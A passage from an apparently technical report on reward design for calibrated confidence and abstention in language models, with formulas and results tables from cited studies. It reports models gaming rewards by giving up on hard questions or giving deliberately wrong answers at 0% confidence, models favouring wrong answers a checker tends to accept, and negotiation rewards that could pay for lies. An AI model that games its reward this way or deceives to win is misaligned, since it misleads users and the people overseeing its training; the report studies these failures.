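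A smaller penalty for errors may not prevent the model from learning to always answer "I don't know". GRPO often divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with only errors and abstentions, this gives the same update whether the penalty for an error is 0.1 points or 9. Once every attempt is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and comparing them no longer changes the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse in training with error penalties.

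Researchers have tried several ways to control refusal:

- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on models that search for information, sets the reward for refusing at 1 minus an adjusted estimate of the chance of success. If that estimate is 0.8, refusing earns only 0.2. A further deduction counters collapse into constant refusal.
- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.
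- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through an answer for a fixed reward, which developers can adjust to change how often it stops. The starting model gives the new stop symbol zero probability, so the method has to leave that symbol out of the KL penalty.

Training a model with the threshold in the prompt has also proved difficult. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths problems with randomly chosen thresholds and the matching penalties in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. The model hardly adjusted to the threshold, and it refused to answer too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues think the changing thresholds made the reward too noisy to learn from.

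### Paying for an honest probability

A model can instead answer every question and state its confidence, leaving the user to decide whether that confidence is high enough. This helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for stating one's true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

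Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this score from the usual reward for correctness:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)².

Suppose the model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of q. With probability p it earns 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it loses q². Its expected reward is therefore

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

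The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the best stated confidence is the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average at a stated confidence of 40%, but −0.09 at 90%. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average at a stated confidence of 60%.

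This reward is closely related to the penalties for guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that we can rescale those penalties so that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. If users' thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each user accepts the answer only if the stated confidence q reaches their threshold, a right answer earns q + (1 − q²)/2 on average and a wrong one earns (1 − q²)/2. Doubling these and subtracting 1 gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Wu and colleagues derived the same connection and used it to replace the random thresholds that had failed in their training.

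### What happened to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen on maths problems or on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many HotpotQA questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They tested each model on similar questions and on other subjects, such as trivia, science and common sense.

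Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right half the time has an error of 0.40.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
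| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On questions similar to those in training, scoring the model's confidence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly improved calibration. On other subjects, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, while scoring confidence roughly halved the original calibration error, though the remaining error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the model also sometimes gave contradictory answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

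A model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error, even though its confidence wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. On HotpotQA, the figure was 69% for the model trained with scored confidence and 50% for the model trained on correctness alone. The model with scored confidence had learned something about which answers to doubt, but its judgement was far from reliable.

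The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward. Damani and colleagues also asked their model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When they asked the model trained on correctness alone to do the same, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model whose reward also scored its stated confidence had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

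*SanSi* (2026) applies the same principle to a model that chooses among fixed options, using the probability of each choice as its stated confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that answer. Suppose the right word for the two-word speaker is A 70% of the time and B otherwise. Rewarding only correctness eventually makes the speaker always say A. With the subtraction, if it says A 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for B. Training therefore makes the speaker say B more often, until it says A 70% of the time. In three runs, this method gave lower calibration error than supervised training, with similar accuracy.

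### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The correctness term in the reward is essential because the Brier score alone can favor useless answers. A model that reports 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average under the Brier score. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and loses nothing.

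Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn this trick. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen with different rewards, including one based on the logarithmic score, which penalises a wrong answer with a reward of log(1 − stated confidence). The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed.

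| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score changes the expected reward for an honest answer from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then gets a higher expected reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. Accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as we would expect if the model was giving up selectively, and some models ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

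The size of the effect is hard to predict. With double weight, accuracy barely changed on one set of maths problems but fell almost to zero on another. A reward can reduce accuracy even when deliberate failure brings no benefit. Tan and colleagues proved that one rule, which heavily punishes extreme overconfidence, gives no such benefit. It still cut accuracy on the easier problems in the second maths set from 53% to 33%. Their proofs identify the best policy for each reward, but training may not find it.

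### Checking claims one at a time

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, so a single score for the whole answer is crude. Rewarding the share of claims that are correct encourages the model to make fewer claims, because one safe claim scores 100% while ten claims with one error score 90%. Rewarding the number of correct claims encourages the model to guess, because lucky guesses can raise the total.

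We could apply the penalty for guessing to each claim, adding 1 point if it is true and subtracting t/(1 − t) points if it is false. The answer with the highest expected score would then include every claim whose probability of being true is above t, even if the claim is obvious or irrelevant. The reward would therefore also need to measure whether each claim helps to answer the question.

Models can also state their confidence in each sentence of an answer, as in a 2026 method that Tan and colleagues describe. The Zhang team that developed it is not the one that trained models on social deduction games. A checker judges whether each sentence is factually correct, and the reward is a logarithmic score of the stated confidence against that judgment.

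Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to state its confidence in each step of a maths solution when only the final answer could be checked. One version multiplied the step confidences and scored the product against whether the final answer was correct. This allows too much confidence in each step, because ten steps at 80% multiply to only 11%. Another version scored the lowest step confidence instead, so the overall confidence could be low only if at least one step's was. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, the calibration error of the step confidences fell from 0.46 before training to 0.31 with multiplication and 0.26 with the lowest confidence.

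All these methods depend on the checker. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance of acceptance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%, so the model earns the most reward by reporting 55% confidence. It also earns more by choosing wrong answers that the checker tends to accept. If the checker is a person, a proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of that person's approval, so any errors that person makes remain in the reward.

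### Dividing the reward for a conversation

In a conversation, the reward may depend on many utterances by two speakers, so it is hard to tell how much each utterance contributed. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this credit assignment problem in simulated social situations such as negotiation and persuasion. Each agent has a private goal, and after the conversation a language model scores how well the agent achieved it.

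Another language model reads the whole conversation and gives each utterance a share of the credit between 0 and 1. The utterance's reward is the final score multiplied by this share. If a negotiation scores 9 out of 10, the offer that led to agreement might get a share of 1 and earn 9 points, while a greeting with a share of 0.2 earns 1.8.

A greeting may still be useful because it builds a relationship that helps later. Yu and colleagues therefore also score utterances on other dimensions, including maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. They put these scores on a common scale and take a weighted average. They train a reward model to predict this average from only the conversation so far, so it can score new utterances before the conversation ends. The resulting agents scored 7.17 for achieving their goals in a hard set of situations and 8.31 in the full set, higher than earlier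 methods.

The method rewards social success, and none of its dimensions directly measures whether a statement is true. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome. If a lie secures the deal, dividing credit accurately would reward the lie more than the honest remarks around it. The method could add truth as another dimension, but someone or something would have to check each statement.

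### Does calibration carry over to questions nobody can check?

These rewards can train a model only on questions with known answers. Their value for other questions depends on whether the model learns a general habit of judging its own evidence. Results from Damani and colleagues suggest that this habit partly carries over to new subjects.

Wu and colleagues also tested their maths-trained model on a subject further from its training, the factual questions in SimpleQA. It answered only about 6% correctly, no better than before training, but its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. With accuracy that low, an error of 0.46 means the model was still greatly overconfident. GPT-5's error on the same test was 0.10.

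A model could achieve part of this improvement just by lowering its confidence in every answer. But the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one also rose, from 56% to 70%, so the model had become better at distinguishing them. Good calibration in training doesn't guarantee this kind of transfer. Wu and colleagues also took confidence from PPO's value function, which estimates the reward still to come. The calibration error of this measure was only 0.06 on hard maths problems, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence, but it was 0.67 on SimpleQA.

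All of these test questions had known answers, so the results show transfer to new subjects but not to questions that nobody can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some reason for caution because it found that training affected performance very differently on checkable and open-ended tasks, although it measured answer quality rather than calibration.

Forecasts would be a better test, because a model has to state its confidence before anyone knows the result. Researchers could also use questions that experts can answer only after long investigation, and keep the answers out of training. Neither method would work for checking whether a model is justified in its confidence that a policy is fair or an essay is good, because people may disagree about which answer is correct.
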